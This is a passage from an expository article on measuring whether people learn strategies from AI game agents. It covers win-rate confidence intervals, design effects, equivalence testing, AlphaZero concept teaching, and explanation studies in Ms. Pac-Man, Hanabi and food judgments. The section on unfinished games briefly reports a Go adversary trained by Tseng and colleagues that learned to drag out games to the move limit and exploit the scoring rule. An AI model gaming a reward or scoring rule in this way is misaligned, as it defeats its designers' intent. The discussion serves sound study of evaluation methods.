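- In the tenth, they removed networks in which accepting losses earned less than avoiding them. Nine out of 20 people then imitated the strategy without error.

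The strategy also became easier. In some early versions, players had to take an exact number of large losses, which they struggled to learn in the time available. In the final version, they could take a loss whenever the network offered one.

These revisions do not make the main result a fluke, because the researchers registered their predictions and analysis before the main experiment and tested them on new people. The experiment shows that a strategy can be very hard for people to discover and still easy enough for many of them to learn. But we can't infer from it how common such machine strategies are, because the researchers kept changing the task during the pilots until they had one.

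Researchers may reasonably revise their explanations in pilots, since better teaching is part of what they are testing. If they revise the game or train a different agent, a success applies only to the final version. This limits what the result shows about interpretability, because someone who wants to understand a particular chess program cannot remove the positions that confuse them or change the rules to simplify its strategy. Researchers who make such changes should also report the failed versions, as Brinkmann and colleagues did, because a reader who saw only the last one would overestimate how easily people learn from machines.

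### Four combinations of adherence and wins

In the table below, "high adherence" means that players followed the strategy clearly more often than untaught players did on the moves where strategies differ. "Many wins" means that their win rate was clearly higher than that of untaught players and close to the machine benchmark.

| Adherence | Wins | What the combination suggests | What to check next |
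|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many | Players used the strategy, and it helped | Whether they still win in new situations without the instructions |
| High | Few | The strategy is weak, or players made a few decisive mistakes | The machine benchmark and the cost of each mistake |
| Low | Many | Players won in another way, or their departures were harmless | What strategy their moves fit best, and whether untaught players win as often |
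| Low | Few | Players did not understand, remember, trust or manage to carry out the strategy | Whether they do better with the instructions in view, and what they say they were trying to do |

Researchers usually hope to find that players follow the strategy closely and win often, and the first flowchart experiment came close to this result. Such a result is good evidence that people can use a strategy, but the pass-code experiment shows why it is weaker evidence that they understand it, especially if the instructions are still on the screen.

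The second flowchart experiment is a mild case of high adherence without the expected success. People with the flowchart followed the strategy more closely than untaught players, but their scores were not significantly higher. The strategy was not at fault, since a program that followed it earned 28.47 points. People with the flowchart averaged 24.02 because they still made mistakes, and untaught players were already doing fairly well.

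Low adherence with many wins can be a sign of skill, as it probably was in Kellin Pelrine's games with the cyclic attack. In a study of many players, it could also mean that the lesson was irrelevant and people won by playing as they always had. Checking whether players carried out the important steps, such as capturing a ring, is more informative here than counting matching moves.

Both can be low for reasons other than the strategy being too hard to understand. The three people in the sixth reward-network pilot understood the strategy but had trouble executing it, and some players in the kitchen game ignored a good tip because they did not believe it. Asking players what they were trying to do can separate these cases, even though their answers are imperfect.

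Researchers should classify individual players in this way before averaging over a group. If half the players follow the strategy perfectly and win while the other half ignore it and lose, the averages will be middling and won't describe any of the players. In the flowchart experiment with equal rewards, people with higher adherence tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55, so adherence accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores between people. Some of that association may reflect attentiveness, since careful players are likely both to follow instructions and to avoid serious mistakes.

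## Analysing wins, losses and draws

Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a win rate of 93%, but the 95% confidence interval for his long-run win rate is about 68% to 99.8%. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, for which the interval is about 30% to 93%.

An exact interval contains every long-run win rate that fits the result. For Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games, it runs from 68% to 99.8%. If his true rate were 68%, he would win 14 or more games only 2.5% of the time, so a lower rate would make his success too unlikely. If it were 99.8%, he would win 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so a higher rate would make his one loss too unlikely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes such an interval as the set of values that a test would not reject.

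Wang and colleagues use exact confidence intervals for their Go programs' win rates. A common approximation takes the win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but for 14 wins in 15 games it gives 81% to 106%, and a win rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, another approximation, always stays between 0% and 100%, and here it gives 70% to 99%.

A wide interval may still be enough to show that a strategy works. If a player of Pelrine's strength who did not know the attack had a 1% chance of beating Leela Zero in each game, the chance of winning six or more games out of nine would be less than one in ten billion. Nine games are therefore enough to show that he had found something that works, but not whether it works 40% or 90% of the time.

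### Games by the same player

These intervals assume that games are independent. If several people play ten games each, their games are not independent, because a strong player will tend to win most of their games and a confused player will tend to lose most of theirs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one player's results are. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of winning and 1 if each player either wins every game or loses every game.

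If a single result has variance σ², two results from the same player have covariance ρσ². A player's total over m games then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is larger than it would be for independent games by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten games per player and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. If ten people play, their 100 games give about as much information as 100 / 3.7 ≈ 27 independent games. For a win rate near 50%, this increases the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about 19.

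If ρ is 0.3 and the average win rate is 50%, the players' own long-run win rates have a standard deviation of 27 points, so some players win less than a quarter of their games and others more than three quarters. In *FlyAI* (2024), 11 people each played ten games of Gobang, a five-in-a-row game, against a simple program. The paper reports a win rate of 0.39 over the 110 games. If the games were independent, the margin of error would be 9 points, but with a ρ of 0.3 it would be about 18.

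Even a small ρ matters when people play many games. *Application of Self-Play Reinforcement Learning to a Four-Player Game of Imperfect Information* (2018) reports how seven people did at the card game Big 2 against a neural network. Together they won 22.5% of about 660 games, but their individual win rates ranged from 8% to 38%. A standard calculation puts ρ at only about 0.03. But one person played 250 of the games, so even this small ρ makes the full set equivalent to only about 120 independent games. This raises the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 8. Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time, which is within that margin, so we can't conclude from the win rate alone that the people were worse than the network.

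If everyone plays the same number of games, researchers can avoid estimating ρ by analysing one win rate per player. Ten players then give ten data points, however many games each plays.

### How many players a study needs

Suppose untaught people win 50% of their games and researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, four out of five such studies would find a significant difference. The number of independent games needed in each group is about

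n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.65, n is about 170 games per group. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,560.

Multiplying 170 by the design effect gives the number of games needed when people play more than once. With ρ = 0.3:

| Games per person | Games per group | People per group |
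|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 374 | 75 |
| 10 | 629 | 63 |
| 40 | 2,159 | 54 |

If each person plays ten games instead of one, each group needs over 100 fewer people. Increasing the number from ten games to 40 reduces the requirement by only nine more, and no number of games would bring it below 51. Once everyone has played a few games, money is better spent on recruiting more players than on adding games.

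Many experiments are much smaller than this. The Connect 4 study had 15 people per group, and each played three scored games after the lesson. If it had used wins as its outcome, it would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 65%, even if all the games had been independent.

### The human games in RuleSmith

In *RuleSmith*, three of the paper's authors each played 40 games of a small strategy game against language-model agents. The Empire side farms and trains soldiers, while the Nomad side raids with fast cavalry. Each person played ten games with each combination of side and opponent, in random order and without knowing which model they faced.

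| Player | Wins against the smaller model | Wins against the larger model | Wins as the Empire | Wins as the Nomads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 2 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 3 | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Total | 55 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

The Wilson intervals are 82% to 96% against the smaller model and 68% to 88% against the larger. The three players had such similar results that pooling them hides little variation. But other players might differ much more, and the paper warns against treating these games as independent draws from a broad population. It is also uncertain whether the larger model was harder to beat. Even if all 120 games were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

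The pooled figures don't show how results changed over time. Most of the 17 losses came in players' first games, before they had paid attention to the scoring rules, and the agents won those games on points at the end. The paper does not list results by game number, but a hypothetical player who lost four of the first eight games and two of the other 32 would have a win rate of 50% at first, 94% later and 85% overall.

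In a teaching experiment, a similar improvement could look as if people were gradually learning the strategy when they had only learned how the game awards points. A short quiz on the rules before the first scored game would prevent much of this confusion.

### Modelling improvement during the test

Researchers can include learning in the analysis instead of averaging over it. One common approach is a logistic model of the chance p that player i wins game number g:

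ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + b·T + c·ln g + d·T·ln g

T is 1 for taught players and 0 for the others. The term uᵢ is player i's general ability, which the model treats as a random draw from a population, and it accounts for the similarity between that player's games. The coefficient b is the head start from teaching, c is the effect of practice, and d is positive if taught players also improve faster.

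Suppose a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.8 and d = 0. A typical untaught player wins the first game 50% of the time and the tenth 86% of the time. For a typical taught player, the figures are 73% and 94%. The benefit of teaching shrinks from 23 percentage points to 8 because both groups are approaching 100%, even though b has not changed. A study with many games per person could therefore report a smaller explanatory effect than a study with few games, even if the lesson was identical.

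This model assumes that practice has a steady effect, which is not always true. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), college students learned unfamiliar games by playing them. In a game about inferring hidden rules, some students tested the rules less in later episodes or stopped altogether, perhaps because it took too much effort. Researchers should plot results by game number before trusting a smooth curve.

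### Draws and unfinished games

The treatment of draws can change the size of a difference. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, compared programs that control two-player teams fighting to hold a zone. If neither team wins within 60 seconds, the game is a draw. A program with hand-written rules and another directed by a language model each played 1,000 games against a third program:

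| | Hand-written rules | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 72.2% | 67.0% | 5.2 points |
| Draws | 11.0% | 13.8% | |
| Losses | 16.8% | 19.2% | |
| Wins plus half of the draws | 77.7% | 73.9% | 3.8 points |
| Wins among games that were not drawn | 81.1% | 77.7% | 3.4 points |

All three measures are reasonable, so researchers should choose one before they see the results. They should also publish the number of wins, draws and losses so that readers can calculate the other two.

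Leaving out draws is a bad choice when a draw is an achievement. For example, a draw is the best possible result against a perfect opponent at noughts and crosses. If teaching raises the share of draws from 30% to 80%, the win rate stays at zero, but counting a draw as half a win raises the average score from 15% to 40%.

Unfinished games also need a scoring rule, and players may exploit it. Tseng and colleagues at first scored unfinished training games from the final board. One of their Go adversaries learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit, and the researchers worried that it could stall in positions it would have lost if play had continued. After they started counting such games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a harsher penalty cut it to 0%. A losing human player may also stall or close the browser, so leaving out unfinished games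 could inflate weak players' win rates.

### Score margins

Score margins can reveal a difference that win rates do not. The people who played Big 2 averaged −0.96 points per game, with a reported uncertainty of 0.38, in a game where the four players' scores add up to zero. If the 0.38 is a standard error, this average is about 2.5 standard errors below zero, whereas the win rate is about 1.5 standard errors below 25%. Both calculations treat the games as independent, so they overstate the evidence, but the margins still provide more information than the win rate from the same games.

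Margins can also mislead, because a few large defeats can dominate an average and a player who is ahead may give up points to protect the win. If the researchers told players only to win, winning by more is not a sign of better understanding. The margin works better as a second measure than as a replacement for wins.

### Sides and starting positions

Suppose players win 60% of their games when they move first and 40% when they move second. If the taught group moves first in 70% of its games and the other group does so in half, the taught group will win 54% and the other group 50%, even if the lesson had no effect. Everyone should therefore play each side equally often, as the players in *RuleSmith* did.

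Researchers should also report results separately for each side. Wang and colleagues tested a simple attack that plays near the edge of the board against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The attack won 45% of its games as white, but it and similar simple attacks almost never won as black. Their wins were usually due to the extra points white gets for moving second.

Starting positions can differ in difficulty even more than sides do. If players win 90% of games from an easy position and 20% from a hard one, a group that plays 60% of its games from the easy position will win 62% overall, while a group that plays 40% from it will win 48%. The simplest solution is to give both groups the same positions and compare players on each position separately. If there are only a few positions, the results may not apply to others, however many people play.

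### Comparing players with the machine benchmark

Researchers should compare a taught group both with people who learned alone and with the machine benchmark. The benchmark program should play the same sides and starting positions as the people. It can play 10,000 games, which leaves a margin of error of less than one percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the people's results.

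Suppose the benchmark is 80%, untaught people win 50% of their games, and a taught player wins 14 of 20. The exact interval for the player's win rate is 46% to 88%. This includes 80%, so the win rate is not significantly different from the benchmark, but it also includes 50%, so 20 games are too few to tell whether the player learned anything.

Treating "no significant difference" as success makes small studies more likely to succeed, because differences are harder to detect with fewer participants. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's next action. One hypothesis was that people's accuracy with machine-made explanations would not differ significantly from their accuracy with a human expert's. A study with very few participants would probably confirm that hypothesis even if the expert's explanations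 were much better.

### What an equivalence test adds

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that players are close to the benchmark. They choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They then test whether the data rule out a shortfall of at least that size, and separately whether the data rule out an equally large excess. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the difference is too small to matter.

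*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and taught players win 78% of their games, against a benchmark of 80%. With the equivalent of 200 independent games, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +3 points, so the players are equivalent to the benchmark within the margin. With the equivalent of 40 games, the interval runs from about −13 to +9 points, so the study can't rule out a shortfall of more than 10 points.

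Hösch and colleagues also had their two programs play each other 1,000 times. The hand-written rules won 51.5% of the games and the language model won 46.4%. Because the difference was not significant (p = 0.103), Hösch and colleagues called the two "statistically equivalent". However, the 90% interval for the rules' lead runs from about 0 to 10 points. The programs would fail an equivalence test that treated leads of up to five points as negligible, and would pass only if that margin were more than 10 points.

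*RuleSmith* is more careful on this point. In 500 games between agents under its optimised rules, the Empire won 47.6%, which is not significantly different from 50%, but the paper notes that this does not establish a true rate between 45% and 55%. The 90% interval runs from about 44% to 51%, so 500 games are not quite enough to place the true rate within that range.

Researchers should set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always pick one wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that its data would support, but presents this only as ruling out larger effects, not as proof of equivalence. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins chosen after seeing the data. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) recommends checking whether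 the conclusion would hold with a different margin, even if the original was chosen in advance.

### Missing players

Suppose 50 people learn from the machine and 50 learn alone, and both groups would win 54% of their games if everyone stayed. Ten of the taught people, who would have won only 30%, find the instructions confusing and leave. The remaining 40 win 60%, so the lesson appears to have raised the win rate by six points. Researchers should therefore try to include everyone they assigned to a group in the analysis, and show how the result would change under different assumptions about the missing games.

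Selecting the best players has a stronger effect. *Learn2Play Bench* recruited 21 to 30 people for each game and compared the top one, three and five records with those of AI agents. The top records are a reasonable measure of what people can achieve, but not of how they typically perform. If 25 people each play ten games with a 50% chance of winning each game, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them will win eight or more.

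### Stopping when ahead

A player's measured win rate depends partly on when they stop playing. In his later attempts against KataGo, Pelrine needed three games to win with one form of the cyclic attack and more than 20 with another. If he stopped after his first win each time, dividing wins by attempts would exaggerate his chance of winning. A player who has a 20% chance of winning each game and always stops at the first win will, on average, report a win rate of 40%.

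The second attack's first win, on the third attempt, is compatible with a chance of winning anywhere from about 1% to 84%. If the first attack's win came on the 21st attempt, the range for that attack is about 0.1% to 17%. Because the ranges overlap, these attempts alone do not prove that the second attack was easier, although they suggest it was.

Researchers can make the same mistake with a whole study by testing for a difference after each tenth of the data and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05. If they do, they will find an effect in nearly one in five studies of a useless lesson. To avoid this, they can fix the number of players in advance or use a sequential design, which sets a stricter threshold for each test.

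### Fixing the analysis in advance

Changing the rules during a test also makes results harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues arranged three games between professional Go players and a program they had built with a vision transformer. One professional, Ryan Li, won his first game after the program misplayed a notoriously difficult opening. At the researchers' request, he avoided that opening in the second game, and the program won. The team disclosed this, but the program's two wins in three games combine results from two sets of conditions.

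A plan written before the experiment should therefore specify:

- the main outcome, including the treatment of draws and unfinished games
- the number of players, the games each will play, and which games count as practice
- the sides and starting positions
- the reasons for excluding anyone
- the statistical model, including how it handles repeated games by one player
- the margin for any equivalence test
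- when the study will stop

Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but they need new games to confirm what they find. One search for balanced rules in *RuleSmith* found a version that gave an exactly even split in a small batch of games, but the Empire won 57.7% of 300 new games under the same rules. Researchers who try several explanations on small groups and keep the most successful one face the same risk, so they should test that explanation on new players.

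## Other tests of understanding and how they compare with play

In a 40-move chess game, a taught strategy and ordinary good play may differ on only one or two moves. To test whether people learned the strategy, researchers can show them only the positions where the two differ and record which moves they choose. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with four of the best chess players in the world.

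### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network, which they define as units of knowledge that help with a task. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. They represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

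The researchers found and selected concepts in five steps:

1. **Choose positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed in strength by 75 Elo points and kept positions in which the two preferred different moves. Knowledge that separates two such strong versions is likely to be advanced.
2. **Compare lines of play.** For each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that its search had rated lower.
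3. **Solve for the concept.** They looked for the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfied v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t. Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. Keeping the total small makes most entries zero, so the concept stays simple. Reversing the inequality finds things that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.
4. **Check that it can be taught.** They collected other positions that fit the same concept and found an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
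5. **Check that it is new.** They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017). Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The surviving concepts are not a fair sample either, because the researchers selected concepts that a neural network could learn from examples, and people may find different things easy.

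### Four grandmasters before and after

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each was given three or four concepts, which differed from player to player. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the lesson and which came after. They never labelled the concepts or described them in words.

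| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, putting a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but without the pawn's advance that trade would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

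The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. Results from the same player tend to be similar, and if each player is counted as one data point, the gain is only just significant (p ≈ 0.045).

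The study also had no control group. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, a player might start looking for strange moves in every puzzle and find some of the solutions without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas, which is reasonable but untested. As a control, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then taken the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison for the student network, which learned a concept faster from positions chosen for that concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

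In this study, an answer is correct if it matches AlphaZero's move, so the test measures how often players choose the same move as AlphaZero in selected positions. It does not show that they would win more games. In a real game, nobody tells a player that a position has a surprising solution. Still, puzzles were a sensible choice, because players this strong could play for months before a few new ideas measurably improved their results.

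It is harder to tell what the players understood. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle but admit that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. The players may have learned a pattern that nobody can yet put into words. In that case, knowledge would have passed from a machine to people, but nobody else would learn from it how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

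### Predicting what the agent will do

The grandmasters were looking for the best move, whereas in forward simulation people have to predict the agent's action, π(s), in a situation s, even if they think it is a mistake. In counterfactual simulation, they have to say how a different situation would change the action. Gyevnar and Towers describe two forms of this test. In one, people look for a changed situation s′ in which the agent would act differently, so that π(s′) ≠ π(s). In the other, they look for one in which it would take a particular action. They can choose from a list of changed situations or edit the original on a screen.

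The noughts-and-crosses position used earlier shows the difference. The agent has crosses in the top-left corner and the centre, and its opponent has noughts in the top-middle and bottom-right squares. Someone who predicts a cross in the bottom-left corner has passed a forward-simulation question, perhaps by remembering the position from the lesson. If the bottom-right nought were in the middle-right square instead, the agent should play in the bottom-right corner to complete the diagonal. A person who knew the order of the rules would predict this move, even if it differed from the answer they had memorised for the first position, but a person relying on memory alone would get it wrong.

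Both tests are easy to score, but Gyevnar and Towers point out weaknesses in them. People can often guess a sensible agent's next move without any explanation. Predicting one action is also weak evidence that someone understands an agent that takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal. The explanation must not name the next action, which rules out some otherwise useful explanations. Many counterfactual explanations have the same problem, because they state the changes that people are supposed to work out. If the question asks for the smallest change that would alter the action, checking the answer can take a lot of computation.

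Guessing is the easiest of these problems to fix. As with adherence, researchers can compare the results with those of people who saw no explanation, and choose positions where the agent does something a sensible person would not expect.

### Understanding a decision tree or reading it

In a 2026 study of 50 people, Qian and colleagues used forward simulation. Participants answered four questions while looking at a decision tree fitted to a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Each question listed values such as 6909.615 for feature 2, 2007.798 for feature 4 and 15111.683 for feature 12, and participants had to find the action the tree assigns to those values.

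The features are 16 numbers that a neural network calculated from the screen, and nobody knows what they mean. The paper works through one example in its published tree. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is no more than 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is no more than 20.08, so the answer is action 7. A person could do this perfectly without knowing that the game has ghosts in it. (The values in the four questions are hundreds of times larger than these thresholds, so the participants may have used a different version of the tree.)

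Qian and colleagues conclude that the policies their method produces remain comprehensible to people, but their test mostly measures how well people can read a tree. If they had shuffled the actions at the ends of the branches, the tree would describe no agent, yet people would presumably read it just as accurately. They also scored answers against the tree rather than the original network, so even a perfect score would not show that anyone could predict the network.

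The same paper includes a tree for Lunar Lander that would allow a better test, because its features are physical quantities such as vertical speed and tilt. The tree first checks how fast the craft is falling, and in the paper's example it fires the main engine to slow the descent. People could study the tree, put it away, and predict what the agent would do if the craft were falling fast, and what would change if it were falling slowly. Qian and colleagues did not run such a test, and they list the meaningless features and the narrow scope of the human study as limitations.

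### Identifying the agent's goal

A person can predict an agent's individual moves without knowing its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of the goal directly in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for every moment it survived. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. The researchers then showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

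Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Guessing at random would give 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
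| A picture highlighting the parts of the screen that most influence the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per type, random variation typically moves these percentages by about two points. The video clearly helped, but the highlighted picture did not. One agent inflated the result for expected rewards. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to die, but averaged only about 30% on the other goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign.

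The best explanation also showed the most of the agent's behaviour, so people may have worked out the goal by watching, as they would from any recording of a game. The researchers compared the results with chance, without a group that saw only the game screen, which makes it hard to tell how much each explanation added to what people could already see.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although the sentence led to far fewer correct answers. When they were very confident in an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and clearer instructions might have improved the results. The agents also sometimes acted in ways that did not serve their goals.

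Goal identification can test whether people understand an agent that learned the wrong goal, which win rates cannot. Nobody would teach people to play like the agent that tries to die, and a player who understood it perfectly and copied it would lose. A test that rewards only good play will therefore miss the understanding that matters most to researchers looking for such agents.

### When prediction and real decisions disagree

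Prediction tests are easier to run than tests in which people do a whole task, so it would be convenient if both gave the same results. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether they do, using photographs of food. In two online experiments, people saw 24 plates and a question about each one, such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanation was four photographs of similar plates for half of the questions, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

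In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction experiment** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
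| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| People who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision experiment** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

Judged only by how accurately people predicted the AI's decisions, the two explanations were equally good. But people who had to make their own decisions noticed the AI's mistakes more often when it showed them similar plates than when it listed ingredients. They still trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients. People in the prediction experiment had preferred the similar plates, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which system people would choose for the real task.

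Explanations helped people overall. People were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% when they saw only the AI's answers, and 74% when they also saw explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave.

Buçinca and colleagues think the experiments disagreed because the tasks required different amounts of attention to the AI. People have to think about the AI to predict its decision, but when they are deciding about food, they can glance at the explanation and move on. Similarly, a player who answers forward-simulation questions correctly may still ignore the strategy when playing against an opponent under time pressure.

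The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, and the prediction group knew the true fat content while the decision group did not. The explanations also stayed on the screen, so nobody had to learn anything. The study is good evidence that a prediction test can give the wrong answer about a real task, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether it happens with strategies that people have learned.

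Asking people to explain themselves can also change what they do. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions about food while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs of similar plates. Most people in the prediction experiment had also preferred these, but most in the decision experiment had not. The researchers suspect that talking made people study the explanations more carefully. Players who have to justify each move during a game may therefore use the strategy better than they would in silence. Asking for reasons after the last scored game is safer.

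### What people say about an agent

Ratings can also disagree with results when people work with an agent instead of judging its advice. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi with two programs. Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to build five piles in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. SmartBot follows rules that a person wrote, while Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning and was then the best program at playing with unfamiliar partners. Everyone played three games with each program without knowing which was which.

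The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable, and said they understood it better and it understood them better. The three players who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games, they had scored 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

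These preferences would be a bad way to choose the higher-scoring partner, but they are not necessarily mistaken. Programs trained like Other-Play can develop private conventions, such as using a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard a particular card. A person can score well with such a partner without knowing what its hints mean, and the scores alone would not show this. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

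The study did not test whether people actually understood SmartBot better. Siu and colleagues could have paused the games and asked people to predict their partner's next move. More accurate predictions of SmartBot's moves would have supported the ratings. The similar scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people played only three games with each partner and the difficulty of each game depended on the cards dealt.

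The ratings of mental effort were misleading in a different way. People reported no clear difference between the two partners, but their comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes took little effort to play with because they had given up on cooperating with it. A low effort rating can therefore mean that an agent is easy to understand or that people have stopped trying.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by their actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change behaviour. Ratings depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them, and researchers too often treat high ratings as proof that an explanation works. The results on Ms. Pac-Man and food support this argument, since the explanations people rated highly were not reliably the ones that helped them.

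Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside objective measures. Ratings can help show whether people are likely to adopt a system, and comparing confidence with accuracy can reveal people who are sure of something false. Such people may be worse off than those who never saw an explanation. In a strategy experiment, researchers could ask players before the games how often they expect to win, then compare their answers with the results.

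### Language models as stand-in subjects

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers give explanations to a language model instead and test whether it can predict what another AI system will do. This test is meant to make the language model use the explanation, unlike asking it to judge the explanation, which gave misleading scores in the circuit study. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) found that the language model can get a high score while barely using the explanation.

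They studied classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. One decided whether a film review was positive, and another identified a person's occupation from a biography. The stand-in received an explanation of how a classifier worked and had to predict the classifier's answers for new texts. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong. A stand-in that always gave the true answer would therefore match the classifier only 50% of the time.

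On several sets of texts, stand-ins matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without any explanation or examples. The classifier was wrong on half of these texts, so even if the stand-ins matched all its correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The same texts probably misled both the language models and the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only slightly. In one test, an explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs that a person was a dentist, while another listed only words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as signs that a person was not. Both led to the same average score of 71.2%.

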